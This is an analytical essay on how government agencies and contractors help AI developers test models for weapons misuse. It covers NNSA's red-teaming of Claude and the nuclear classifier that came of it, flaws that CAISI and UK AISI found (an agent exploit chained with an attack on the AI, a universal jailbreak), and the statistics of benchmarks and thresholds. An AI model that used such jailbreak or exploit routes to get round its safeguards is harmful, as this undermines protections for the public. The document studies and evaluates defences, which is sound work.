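Anthropic's work with NNSA is a good test of whether officials can pass on such knowledge. In April 2024, NNSA specialists began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, looking for ways people could misuse it to develop nuclear weapons. They later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme planned to run until February 2025. Axios reported that the work placed a Claude model in a Top Secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

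Letting officials run the model inside a classified system solves part of the secrecy problem. Specialists can ask questions that contain secrets and check the answers against classified facts without the company seeing the questions or the answers. But the company then learns little it can use. Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings because they were sensitive, although it said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

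After a year of red-teaming, NNSA drew up a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that help distinguish conversations about building a weapon from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier that checks conversations with Claude as they happen.

NNSA and Anthropic needed examples to test the classifier, but NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated test prompts instead of taking them from real chats, as a company spokesperson explained in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It used some example prompts from NNSA to generate more than 300 synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and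 sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked that the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier in response to their comments and repeated the process.

The partnership therefore shows that officials can turn at least some of what they know into a form a company can build on. It is less clear how much of the list depended on secrets. If NNSA could safely share it, nuclear physicists outside government might have been able to write much of it. They could probably have written some of it, because naming suspicious topics doesn't require a clearance. NNSA has the advantage of knowing which topics matter to a real weapons effort and which are distractions, and a good ranking of public facts can be more useful than the facts alone.

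One way to test whether officials have unique knowledge would be to have independent physicists write a rival list, build a second classifier from it and run both on the same conversations. The claim would have direct support if the NNSA version caught conversations that the other missed. If the two performed equally well, the partnership would have been useful mainly for its labour and official approval. Anthropic's account of the project includes no such comparison.

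The arrangement also depended on political goodwill. On February 27, 2026, during the Pentagon contract dispute, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). An NNSA spokesperson then said that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The dispute was not about the nuclear classifier, and Anthropic could keep running it regardless of the review's outcome. But the classifier's list, based on conversations with models from 2024 and early 2025, will become less useful as models and users change, and updating it would be harder without the department's help. A developer that relies on officials for facts it can't get elsewhere also has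 to plan for losing access to those facts.

### What the classifier's results can support

Anthropic's published figures come from a preliminary test on the synthetic prompts. The classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly, which most reports give as 96% accuracy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* also reports the miss rate, with 5.2% of the harmful conversations classified as benign.

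The significance of having no false alarms depends on how many prompts were benign. Anthropic's account doesn't include that number, but the other figures allow an estimate. Every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. These errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of all prompts were harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). If there were 300 prompts, roughly 220 were harmful and only about 80 were benign.

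A classifier that raises no false alarms on 80 benign prompts can still raise them fairly often. If its true false-alarm rate is *p*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is close to 3/*n* unless the test is very small. With 80 prompts, the bound is about 3/80, or 3.75%, which would mean up to about 37,500 false alarms across a million benign conversations.

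The same calculation shows how large a test would have to be to rule out such a high number:

| Benign prompts tested, with no false alarms | 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate | False alarms per million benign conversations, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.75% | 37,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

These are upper bounds, and the real rate could be much lower. The difference matters because attempts to build a nuclear weapon are rare. Suppose 100 harmful conversations are mixed in with the million benign ones. At a detection rate of 94.8%, the classifier catches about 95 of them. If it also raises 37,500 false alarms, only about one flag in 400 is correct. With 100 false alarms, nearly half are correct. A test with 80 benign prompts is too small to distinguish these two cases, which would matter to someone who had to suspend an account after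 each flag.

The calculation also assumes that the benign prompts were a random sample of real conversations, but they were synthetic. Anthropic took the zero as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. But in use, it flagged some harmless conversations about nuclear weapons, including ones about recent events in the Middle East. Another system then reviewed several flagged conversations together and correctly identified the Middle East ones as discussions of current events. This review makes the false alarms less serious, as long as nobody loses an account before it happens.

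With about 220 harmful prompts, the 95% range for the detection rate runs from roughly 91% to 97%. The misses are also unlikely to be spread evenly, so a user who found a wording that the classifier missed could use it again. Anthropic reports that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from its red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This shows that the classifier worked on prompts it had not been tuned to, but company staff imitating misuse may not behave like a determined weapons programme.

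The score also does not show whether NNSA's list was complete. The agency supplied the indicators and the example prompts, then checked the labels, so a warning sign its specialists had overlooked would probably be missing from the test too. The 96.2% measures how well Anthropic reproduced NNSA's judgement. That is valuable if the judgement is good, and those who appeal to official expertise are asking the public to accept that it is.

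### A model with no secrets in its training data

A critic might object that the red-teaming proves little if the model's training data never contained secret material, because a model can't repeat a classified design it has never encountered. If NNSA's specialists get nothing useful out of the model, their questions may have been poor, the safeguards may have held, or the model may have had nothing useful to reveal. The result would not show that the questions were thorough enough to test a more capable model.

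Published information on training data makes this worry reasonable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists public web pages, non-public data from third parties, material from contractors, data from users who opted in and data the company generated. The list does not include classified weapons information. The non-public sources could in principle have contained something sensitive, but nothing suggests that they did. The models NNSA tested in 2024 were also older than the two the card covers.

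However, the reason a model is unhelpful matters little when deciding whether to release it, because the public will use the same model with the same gaps in its knowledge. The objection also depends on viewing a model as a store of documents. A capable model might combine public facts, fill a gap by calculation and arrive at a government secret that wasn't in its training data. NNSA's specialists are well placed to notice this because they know the secret, whereas a developer's physicists might see only a plausible guess.

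The objection is stronger against claims meant to hold for later models. A later model might reason well enough to make the missing connection, so a clean result from Claude 3 Sonnet is weak evidence about its successors. The classifier partly avoids this problem because it detects signs of misuse in the conversation and can flag a user even when the model has no helpful information to give. But NNSA based its indicators partly on its red-teaming. If its specialists mostly saw unsuccessful conversations with models that lacked the relevant information, they may have learned less about what a successful conversation looks like.

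Officials could test their questions by planting a fact. They would give one copy of the model a piece of harmless but obscure technical information, leave it out of another copy, and ask specialists who don't know which copy has it to find out. If the specialists failed, their finding nothing in the real model would deserve little confidence. In a secure facility, NNSA could even plant a real secret, but it would then have to keep that copy secured.

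Outsiders have little way to tell whether nuclear tests have improved since. The contents of the 2025 system card list a section on radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in July for Claude Opus 5, lists chemical and biological evaluations but has no nuclear section, so readers can't use the listed evaluations to compare the two models' nuclear risk. NNSA may have tested Opus 5 anyway, and Anthropic may have moved the subject to another document or kept it secret.

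### What CAISI and UK AISI found in 2025

The work of two other agencies, CAISI and UK AISI, offers better public evidence that official testers improve safety. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described faults that these agencies had found in their systems, and both companies changed their systems as a result. The faults were mostly in safeguards and product security, so they bear less on threat models than the nuclear work does.

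In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI's team found two previously unknown security flaws. The team first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after further work it combined them with an attack on the AI system itself, and the combination succeeded about half the time. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

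UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It met OpenAI's staff about once a week, and each round of attacks led to changes and then another round. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response to some, OpenAI changed its products, and in response to others it retrained the classifiers or changed how it enforced its policies. According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end, when an attack that got past all of them required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings during development.

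Anthropic had both agencies test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses against jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the agencies found several kinds of weakness, some before release and some after. Anthropic patched some of these individually, but it restructured the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because patching only that attack would have left the system open to similar ones.

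The companies are the main source for this account, and both had reasons to look cooperative. The agencies support it in general terms but add little. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) states that CAISI helped identify security issues and refers readers to the companies' own posts. The public therefore knows about the faults that the companies chose to describe, most of which they had already fixed, but not how many others the agencies found or whether either company rejected any findings.

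The companies describe testers who were good at machine learning and cybersecurity, worked on the problem for months and had unusual access, so these results do not prove that officials hold secret facts. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed and a view of its monitoring systems' reasoning. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic showed testers its classifiers' scores so they could tell how close an attack had come to succeeding. This kind of access was necessary for the work, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

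Private specialists with the same access and time might have found many of the same faults. OpenAI also used other outside testers, and its biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns. A fair comparison would give a private team and a government team equal access to the same system and count the serious faults that each found alone. Until someone does this, the 2025 findings are good evidence for letting skilled outsiders test a product thoroughly, but only weak evidence that they need to work for a government.

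OpenAI acknowledged that real attackers would lack the information and conditions that UK AISI had, and that some of the faults would have been much harder for them to find. Finding and fixing faults under easy conditions is sensible, but the number of faults found is not an estimate of how often attackers would succeed.

Anthropic did credit the agencies with one contribution closer to the kind the four-premise argument describes. It said that government expertise included intelligence analysis and threat modelling, and that CAISI and UK AISI had helped it see where its threat models might need more evidence. Anthropic doesn't name an assumption that changed, so readers can't tell whether the officials supplied a fact the company could not have known or asked a good question that any careful reviewer might have asked.

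## Where scenario material comes from and what is lost on the way

Provenance is the record of where a piece of scenario material came from and who changed it. For the official's incident reports in the water-utility test, a good record would list the agency, the number and dates of the incidents, and anyone who edited the reports before the developer saw them. If all the incidents turned out to come from one badly run utility, the developer could restore the phone code it had removed.

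A lot can change between the original observation and the finished scenario. Suppose an informant of uncertain reliability tells an intelligence agency that six criminals got into a utility's network with a laptop that an employee had sold them. To share its report, the agency removes the references to the informant and the place. The developer reads only that criminals have used staff laptops to break into utilities, and it gives every volunteer a staff laptop. The scenario now omits the doubt about the informant and the corrupt employee's role, and each volunteer works alone rather than in a group of six. The laptop also helps volunteers both with and without the AI model, so the measured uplift may fall.

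### Classified intelligence and Restricted Data

Classified intelligence is the hardest material to check. A reviewer needs a clearance and an official reason to see the particular report, and most people who have both work for the government. Agencies also collect more on adversaries they already watch, so scenarios based on their files will probably feature familiar foreign intelligence services more often than unknown groups. Analysts usually state how confident they are in their judgements, but this is easily left out when someone shortens a report for readers without clearances.

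Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists until the government removes it from that category. Most other information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. Restricted Data also includes data on producing plutonium and enriched uranium and on using them to generate energy, although the government has declassified much of the reactor data.

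A developer would therefore need government approval for its premises and computers before it could store weapons data on its servers, and every employee who handled the data would need a clearance and a work-related reason. An ordinary research network, open to hundreds of staff of many nationalities, would not qualify. The developer would also have to protect the test logs and any model that had learned from the data and might repeat it.

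The Act may even cover data that a company works out for itself. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to block an article on the hydrogen bomb in the magazine *The Progressive*, although the article's author said he had used no secret documents. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the law covers ideas that private citizens develop on their own. A developer whose physicists write an accurate answer key for a test on bomb design takes a legal risk that it would not take with a test on reactor safety. NNSA's list of risk indicators avoided this problem because the agency wrote it for readers without access to secret information.

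### Testing nuclear knowledge with public material

A developer testing a model's nuclear knowledge on its own has to use unclassified questions. For its o1 model, released in December 2024, OpenAI used two sets of multiple-choice questions. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, including enrichment, reactor physics, the theft of nuclear material and weapons physics. The other had 87 questions that required expert or tacit knowledge, connections between fields and extra calculations. Experts also held open-ended conversations with the model to see whether it could help with the steps of developing a weapon.

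The version of o1 with safeguards answered 70% of the 87 harder questions correctly, and with so few questions the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 80%. It matters more which questions the model got wrong. The roughly 26 it missed might cover every obstacle that would stop a weapon builder or none of them, and only someone who knows those obstacles could tell.

According to OpenAI, one nuclear engineer at MIT, Jake Hecla, wrote both sets of questions. Other physicists could check his answers against published work, which is an advantage over classified material. His choice of questions is harder to check, and if he overlooked a subject, it could be missing from all 309 questions.

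OpenAI acknowledged these limits in the o1 system card, the safety report it published with the model. It believed, from unclassified information, that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. But it said this assessment was "limited by what we can test" and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Energy Department. o1 did fairly well on the proxy questions, so its scores don't support OpenAI's conclusion. The experts' conversations with the model are better evidence for it, although they also lacked classified data.

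Nuclear weapons have since become less prominent in OpenAI's system cards. The *o3-mini System Card*, from early 2025, rated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one category. The tracked categories in the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, from November 2026, are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may still ask nuclear questions in its additional assessments.

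Another developer, xAI, wrote in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that it did not evaluate nuclear or radiological capabilities. It considered the general risk of its models enabling malicious use to be low, given the strong existing controls against the spread of such weapons. This is reasonable in that nobody can build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, whatever help a model gives. But the company's judgement depends on how well governments guard those materials, which officials know much better than xAI does. And without a test, xAI would not notice if a later model began to help people get around the controls.

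### Published research and official lists

Published research is the easiest material to check, since anyone can read a paper and a competent laboratory can try to repeat the experiment. But journals are more likely to publish experiments that worked, so a scenario based on papers may make a process look easier than it is. Papers also tend to leave out the practical skills that a trained chemist takes for granted.

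Many developers test chemical knowledge with WMDP-Chem, a public multiple-choice test. Specialists wrote its questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes the test as a proxy for hazardous knowledge and says it leaves out directly sensitive information. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that a score doesn't show whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation or could apply its knowledge to a multi-step task.

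Public tests also become less informative as models improve. The RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information. The harder tasks still distinguish between models, and recent progress has been concentrated in them. A developer that reports only an average over all the tasks would hide much of that progress.

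Test writers can start from official lists of dangerous substances. Some lists are public, such as the US schedules of controlled drugs. Others are controlled unclassified information, which law or government policy protects even though it is not secret, so outsiders usually need a government purpose to see them. Anyone can check whether a substance is on a public list, but only a specialist can judge whether the list is complete. Lists tend to be out of date because officials add a substance only after someone has recognised the danger.

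A list of names can also mislead a developer about its safeguards. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a set of chemistry tests, found that whether models refused depended strongly on how a question represented the molecule. A developer might test every common name on a list, see the model refuse each time, and miss that it answers when a user writes the same molecule in chemical notation.

### Synthetic prompts and past incidents

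Developers can use software to turn a short list into thousands of test prompts. *SoSBench* (2025), a safety benchmark covering six scientific fields, starts with terms from regulations, puts them into templates, and repeatedly alters and validates the resulting prompts. Anyone with the original terms and the software can rerun the process to check it.

A large number of prompts can cover a narrow range of attacks. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon, 2025) describes a method that starts with seed prompts that people have identified as likely to break Amazon's rules. A language model writes more prompts like them, and those that produce a forbidden answer become examples for the next round. This efficiently finds many versions of a known weakness. But a thousand prompts made from ten seeds are closer to ten ideas than to a thousand, and an attack that resembles none of the seeds may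 never appear.

Models can also introduce errors when they label prompts. *SciHazard* (2026) uses a committee of language models to classify the apparent intent of each query. A fixed table combines this classification with another rating to give a severity from 1 to 5. When the other rating is at its highest, a question about how something works has a severity of 3 and one about maximising yield has a severity of 5, so mistaking a student's question for an attempt to increase yield would raise the severity by two levels. Such errors may be rare, since every disagreement in the benchmark's validation was between neighbouring levels. Even if the labels are consistent, a chemist or biologist still needs to confirm that the levels match real danger.

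Scenarios based on past incidents draw on real attacks. Victims, police and insurers can often confirm the details, but outsiders have to rely on what those parties release. The records also overrepresent attacks that are easy to notice. Suppose that extortionists and data thieves each break into 50 water utilities. The utilities discover 40 of the extortionists' break-ins, because most extortionists demand money, but only 10 of the thefts. Extortion then makes up 80% of the records but only half of the attacks, so a developer that follows the records will write four extortion scenarios for every one about theft.

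Incidents from before a model's release are also weak evidence of what attackers would attempt with its help. A crew that gave up at the phone code in 2023 might use the model to get past it in 2026.

### Experts and contractors

Expert interviews can supply facts that no document contains, such as which step of an attack usually fails. Other experts can check these facts by answering the same questions separately. But experts may forget how much a novice doesn't know. Many of them also trained in the same few places, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems.

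A developer without such experts on its staff can buy the whole test. Amazon did this for several kinds of weapon when it tested Nova:

- For biological weapons, a Deloitte team asked the model 30 questions and judged whether the answers were accurate and useful to someone who wanted to do harm. It then looked more closely at the questions that had produced worrying answers.
- For chemistry, the Gomes Group at Carnegie Mellon University used a list of 39 hazardous chemicals, including controlled drugs and chemical warfare agents. It also examined whether a user could combine harmless-looking steps into something dangerous, through purchases and remote mixing.
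- For nuclear and radiological weapons, the consultancy Nemesys Insights had eight experts in two teams plan crimes over six hours. One scenario was an attack with radioactive cobalt-60, and the other was the acquisition and smuggling of highly enriched uranium. Tests of the model's answers and uplift studies followed.

The contractor and the developer can check such tests, but outsiders usually can't. Amazon's account of these tests describes the methods but gives no scores for the biological or nuclear work, so readers can't tell how dangerous the specialists found the model. A contractor that has written 30 biology questions for one client will also be tempted to offer them to the next, even if the new client's model calls for different ones.

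Amazon chose its partners partly for their work with other AI developers and their contributions to government and industry standards. That experience probably improved the tests. Through the same work, one partner's view of a threat can also reach several developers and the officials who write the standards, and they may later cite one another as agreeing.

### DualChem

In October 2026 the testing company Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with CAISI. The two had been partners since February 2025 under an agreement that lets government and industry do joint research. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that when Scale asked where to start, the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts curated the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them.

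DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Scale presented it as different from earlier tests, which had concentrated on openly harmful requests, because its questions could come from either an honest chemist or a dangerous one. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of asking how to synthesise a protein, a process that can make something good or bad.

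Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Experts curated the questions, so the margin of error for dual-use chemistry in general may be larger than the roughly four percentage points that a random sample would give. NIST's guidance distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, as Jamison (2026) explains in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*.

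Scale wanted to learn how much a novice would gain from using a model, but accuracy also differs from this uplift. The best model answered 67% of the questions correctly. If novices could answer 55% with web search, copying all the model's answers would raise their score by 12 percentage points. If they could answer only 10% with web search, it would raise their score by 57 points.

Scale also found that the models' severity ratings for the questions differed significantly from the experts'. Even when a model recognised a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered. Sehwag had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

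This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on the model to judge the danger. Its size depends partly on how well the experts agreed, which FedScoop does not report. If two chemists often gave the same question different ratings, no model could match both. *onepot-Bench 0* supports the broader finding, since many of the models tested either refused harmless chemistry or answered questions about controlled substances too freely.

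All the DualChem figures come from Scale, which builds tests for public and private clients. Fenkell told FedScoop that it could easily produce more such tests in any field the government cares about. A finding that models handle chemistry badly helps Scale sell that work. The finding may still be right, but it would be more convincing if a team with nothing to sell replicated it.

### Test data that developers never see

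Fenkell said it was important to keep DualChem's data away from the models. A model that has seen the questions during training can reproduce the answers. If it has memorised a fifth of a test and can work out half of the rest, it will score 60% (20 plus half of 80), although its real ability is closer to 50%.

NIST has built a platform around the same concern, described in a road map for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which began in July (NIST, 2026). Outside organisations supply data that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Developers submit their models, and NIST runs them on the withheld data in a closed environment. It then publishes each model's name and score, with a measure of uncertainty.

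AITE's first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, according to NIST's *FAQs*. It does not yet test for weapons. But NIST intends the finished platform to be secure enough for controlled unclassified information, so an agency could in principle supply threat material that it would not publish. Restricted Data is classified, so it would need a different system.

Withholding the data protects the score but makes the test harder to check. Any chemist can point out a wrong answer in a public test, but an error in the data supplied to AITE could affect every model's score, and readers of the public results could not find it. NIST also warns against expecting performance on its small number of tasks to carry over to new ones. In the early phases, it will choose data suppliers partly by how easily their tests fit the platform, which may leave out important tests that are awkward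 to run.

### Circular sourcing

Circular sourcing occurs when a developer supports a claim by citing an agency that relied on the developer for it. Suppose a developer suspects that small criminal groups have started using AI to break into water utilities, and tells an agency. The agency includes the suspicion in a threat assessment, and a contractor uses the assessment to write a test scenario. The developer's next safety report then cites the agency and the contractor to show that the threat is real, so readers see three organisations agreeing when only the developer had any evidence.

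A calculation shows how much this can mislead. Suppose a reader initially gives the claim a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, so each independent report triples the odds. With *k* independent origins:

odds after reading = (1/9) × 3ᵏ

Three independent reports raise the odds to 27 to 9, a probability of 75%. If the reports have only two separate origins, the probability is 50%. If all three have one origin, the odds rise only once, to 3 to 9, and the probability is 25%. Someone who mistakes that repeated claim for three separate findings will be three times as confident as the evidence justifies.

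Repetition can still add evidence if the agency checks the claim before passing it on. If a weak check multiplies the odds by 1.5, they become 4.5 to 9, or a probability of about 33%.

The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 shows both possibilities. Anyone who heard about Amazon's jailbreak from both Anthropic and a White House official would have heard about the same discovery twice. But when Anthropic repeated the experiment on other models, it produced new evidence.

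Secrecy makes circular sourcing harder to detect. When an agency removes the sources from an assessment, it may also remove the developer's name, and the developer could then mistake its own suspicion for independent intelligence. The developer could ask whether the assessment relied on anything it had supplied, and the agency could often answer yes or no without revealing any other source.

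## What it means for a threat model to be distorted

A set of threat scenarios is distorted when the risk it implies differs systematically from the risk that the available evidence supports. For example, a developer that mistakes its own suspicion of a threat for independent intelligence will take that threat too seriously. If it then builds most of its scenarios around that threat, the whole set becomes distorted.

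The gap has to be systematic to count as distortion. Every estimate contains errors, and many of them cancel out, but errors that all point the same way do not. Experts who have read only about spectacular break-ins, for example, will make errors of this kind.

Whether a threat model is distorted depends on the evidence available at the time, so a surprising attack next year would not prove that this year's model was distorted. People also have access to different evidence, so an official who has read a classified report and an academic who hasn't may disagree about whether the same scenarios are distorted, even if both reason well.

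### Calculating the risk

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* treats risk as the product of how often people start an attack, how likely the attack is to succeed, and how much harm it then does. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also separates the risk without AI from the risk that AI adds. A simple formula for the added risk is:

added risk = sum over scenarios of (attempts per year × success probability the model adds × harm per success)

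Suppose a new model could help with three crimes:

| Scenario | Attempts per year | Success probability the model adds | Harm per success ($ million) | Added risk ($ million per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Shutdown of a hospital chain's computers | 10 | 0.05 | 400 | 200 |
| Large-scale fraud | 1,000 | 0.01 | 20 | 200 |

The model adds $600 million of expected harm a year. If the developer tests only the biological scenario, it measures $200 million of this. If it then adds safeguards that completely stop the model from helping with biological attacks, the measured risk falls to zero, but the real risk falls by only a third, to $400 million.

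The three scenarios are equal only on average. The model would cause one extra biological catastrophe every 5,000 years and ten extra frauds every year. A government might reasonably worry more about the catastrophe, because a country can absorb a steady loss more easily than a sudden one of $1 trillion. The formula doesn't include this preference, so anyone who has it should state it separately.

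The formula also assumes that the model doesn't change the number of attempts. Suppose 10% of frauds succeed without the model and 11% with it. At 1,000 attempts a year, the annual loss rises from $2,000 million to $2,200 million, which gives the 200 in the table. If the model also makes fraud so easy that attempts rise to 1,500, the loss is $3,300 million and the added risk is $1,300 million. A test with volunteers wouldn't measure the rise in attempts, because every volunteer attempts the crime when asked.

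This may be a common problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied the methodology to nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that current AI added risk in seven of them. None of the four factors it considered (the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack) accounted for most of the increase. The results are tentative, but if they are roughly right, a developer that measures only the chance of success misses much of the risk its model adds.

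### Four kinds of distortion

A threat model can leave out scenarios altogether, as the developer's test left out the hospital shutdown and the fraud. Such gaps are hard to notice because every number in the developer's report may be correct. Every threat model has to leave something out. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* combines lists of attackers, targets and types of cyberattack, which gives 560 combinations in its example. It then keeps a small number, favouring attacks that were common in the past and dropping unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded defence site. It also adds some new attacks, because favouring past ones would exclude those that only AI makes possible. Dropping hundreds of combinations is harmless if those that remain are good stand-ins, but it distorts the threat model if the dropped scenarios share a feature that no remaining scenario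 has, such as a government using the AI model against its own citizens.

A set can also include every important scenario but give them the wrong weights, because the developer misjudges the number of attempts or the model's effect on their success. Suppose an official tells the developer about one alarming plot, and the developer raises its estimate of biological attempts from 0.01 to 0.1 a year. That scenario's added risk rises to 2,000, and its share of the total goes from a third to 83%. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that successful biological attacks are exceedingly rare, and when events are rare, a wide range of estimates can fit the record. If records showed no attempts of some kind in 50 years, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate would be about 0.06 (3 divided by 50), so estimates of 0.01 and 0.06 would both fit. A cautious developer could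 defend using 0.06, but using the upper bound for biology and its best guess for fraud would distort the comparison.

Errors in severity are errors about how much harm a successful attack does. Suppose only one in ten successful biological attacks would spread widely and cost $1 trillion, while the other nine would cost $1 billion each. The average is then about $101 billion, and the added risk is about 20 instead of 200. A developer that treats the worst case as typical overstates this risk tenfold. It could also understate the harm of the hospital shutdown by counting the ransom and ignoring the cancelled operations. Putting deaths and money on one scale takes a value judgement, so two people can use different conversions without distorting the threat model, as long as both publish them.

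A developer or an official can also set the threshold to produce a result they want. This changes the verdict without changing the measurements, so "not dangerous" implies less risk than the evidence supports. In the water-utility test, the developer chose a threshold of 25 points and then measured an uplift of 20. If it had seen the 20 first and picked 25 because it wanted to release the model, the published numbers would be identical. To tell the two cases apart, an outsider needs to know when and why the developer chose the threshold.

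### A threshold that moved

Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons shows how hard this judgement can be. In April 2026, it covered any model that could "significantly help" attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, cause catastrophes far worse than COVID-19. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, this model and many others already met the threshold because they made such teams more productive in general. The company said it had meant a much larger change, like constant access to a world-leading expert. Mythos Preview did not meet the threshold on that reading, and Anthropic said it would probably revise the wording.

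By September the threshold covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic reported that its models might give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold.

The change looks suspicious because Anthropic replaced a threshold its models may already have crossed with one they had not. In its favour, Anthropic had explained the problem months earlier and gave a reason unrelated to any particular release. If ordinary productivity gains counted, almost any useful model would cross the threshold, and it would no longer separate dangerous models from the rest. Readers could judge the change more easily if Anthropic reported each new model's result under both wordings.

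The evidence that Anthropic's models fall short has also weakened. In a September report quoted by WDBO, the company wrote that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that the evidence for current models was "no longer certain". *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated test for this threshold dated from May.

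### Openly stated priorities

A developer can prioritize one threat without distorting its threat model. Anthropic states in the Mythos Preview card that it focuses mainly on the chemical and biological risks with the largest consequences. In a post, its red team describes AI-enabled biological attacks as low-probability, high-impact scenarios and explains why Anthropic tests for them anyway. Because Anthropic has stated its priority and its reasons, a reader who thinks fraud deserves more attention can dispute them directly.

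Prioritizing one threat becomes a distortion when someone claims more than the tests support. In the example with three crimes, the developer could accurately write that it had dealt with the biological scenario, which makes up about a third of the risk it estimates, but not that the model was now safe. Other people can also cause the distortion, for instance a minister who quotes the clean biological result without its limits.

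A developer can be open about its priorities and still have a distorted threat model if it gives a threat the wrong weight. For example, it might announce that it puts biological threats first because it expects an attempted attack every ten years, when the evidence supports one every hundred.

### How a truthful tester can steer a decision

All four kinds of distortion involve an error or a concealed motive. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a person can steer a decision without either. In its example, a prosecutor chooses which investigation to run and must report the full result to a rational judge, who knows that the prosecutor wants a conviction. The judge still convicts twice as often as she would with perfect information.

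The same numbers work for AI models. Suppose a government tester wants as many models restricted as possible, and a minister makes the decision. Both believe that 30% of new models are dangerous. The minister restricts a model if it is at least 50% likely to be dangerous. The tester chooses the test and reports every result truthfully. Out of 100 models, 30 are dangerous and 70 are safe:

| Test | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Models restricted | Correct decisions |
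|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 100% | 30 | 100 |
| Designed by the tester | 30 | 30 | 50% | 60 | 70 |
| Too many false alarms | 30 | 40 | 43% | 0 | 70 |

With no test, the minister releases every model, because the 30% chance that a model is dangerous is below her limit. The tester's best design flags every dangerous model and three sevenths of the safe ones. Half of the flagged models are then dangerous, which is just enough for the minister to restrict all 60. If the tester flagged ten more safe models, only 43% of the flagged models would be dangerous, and the minister would ignore the flags.

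More generally, the tester can get restrictions in a share of cases equal to the starting belief divided by the minister's limit. Here that share is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If the minister demanded 75% certainty, it would fall to 40%.

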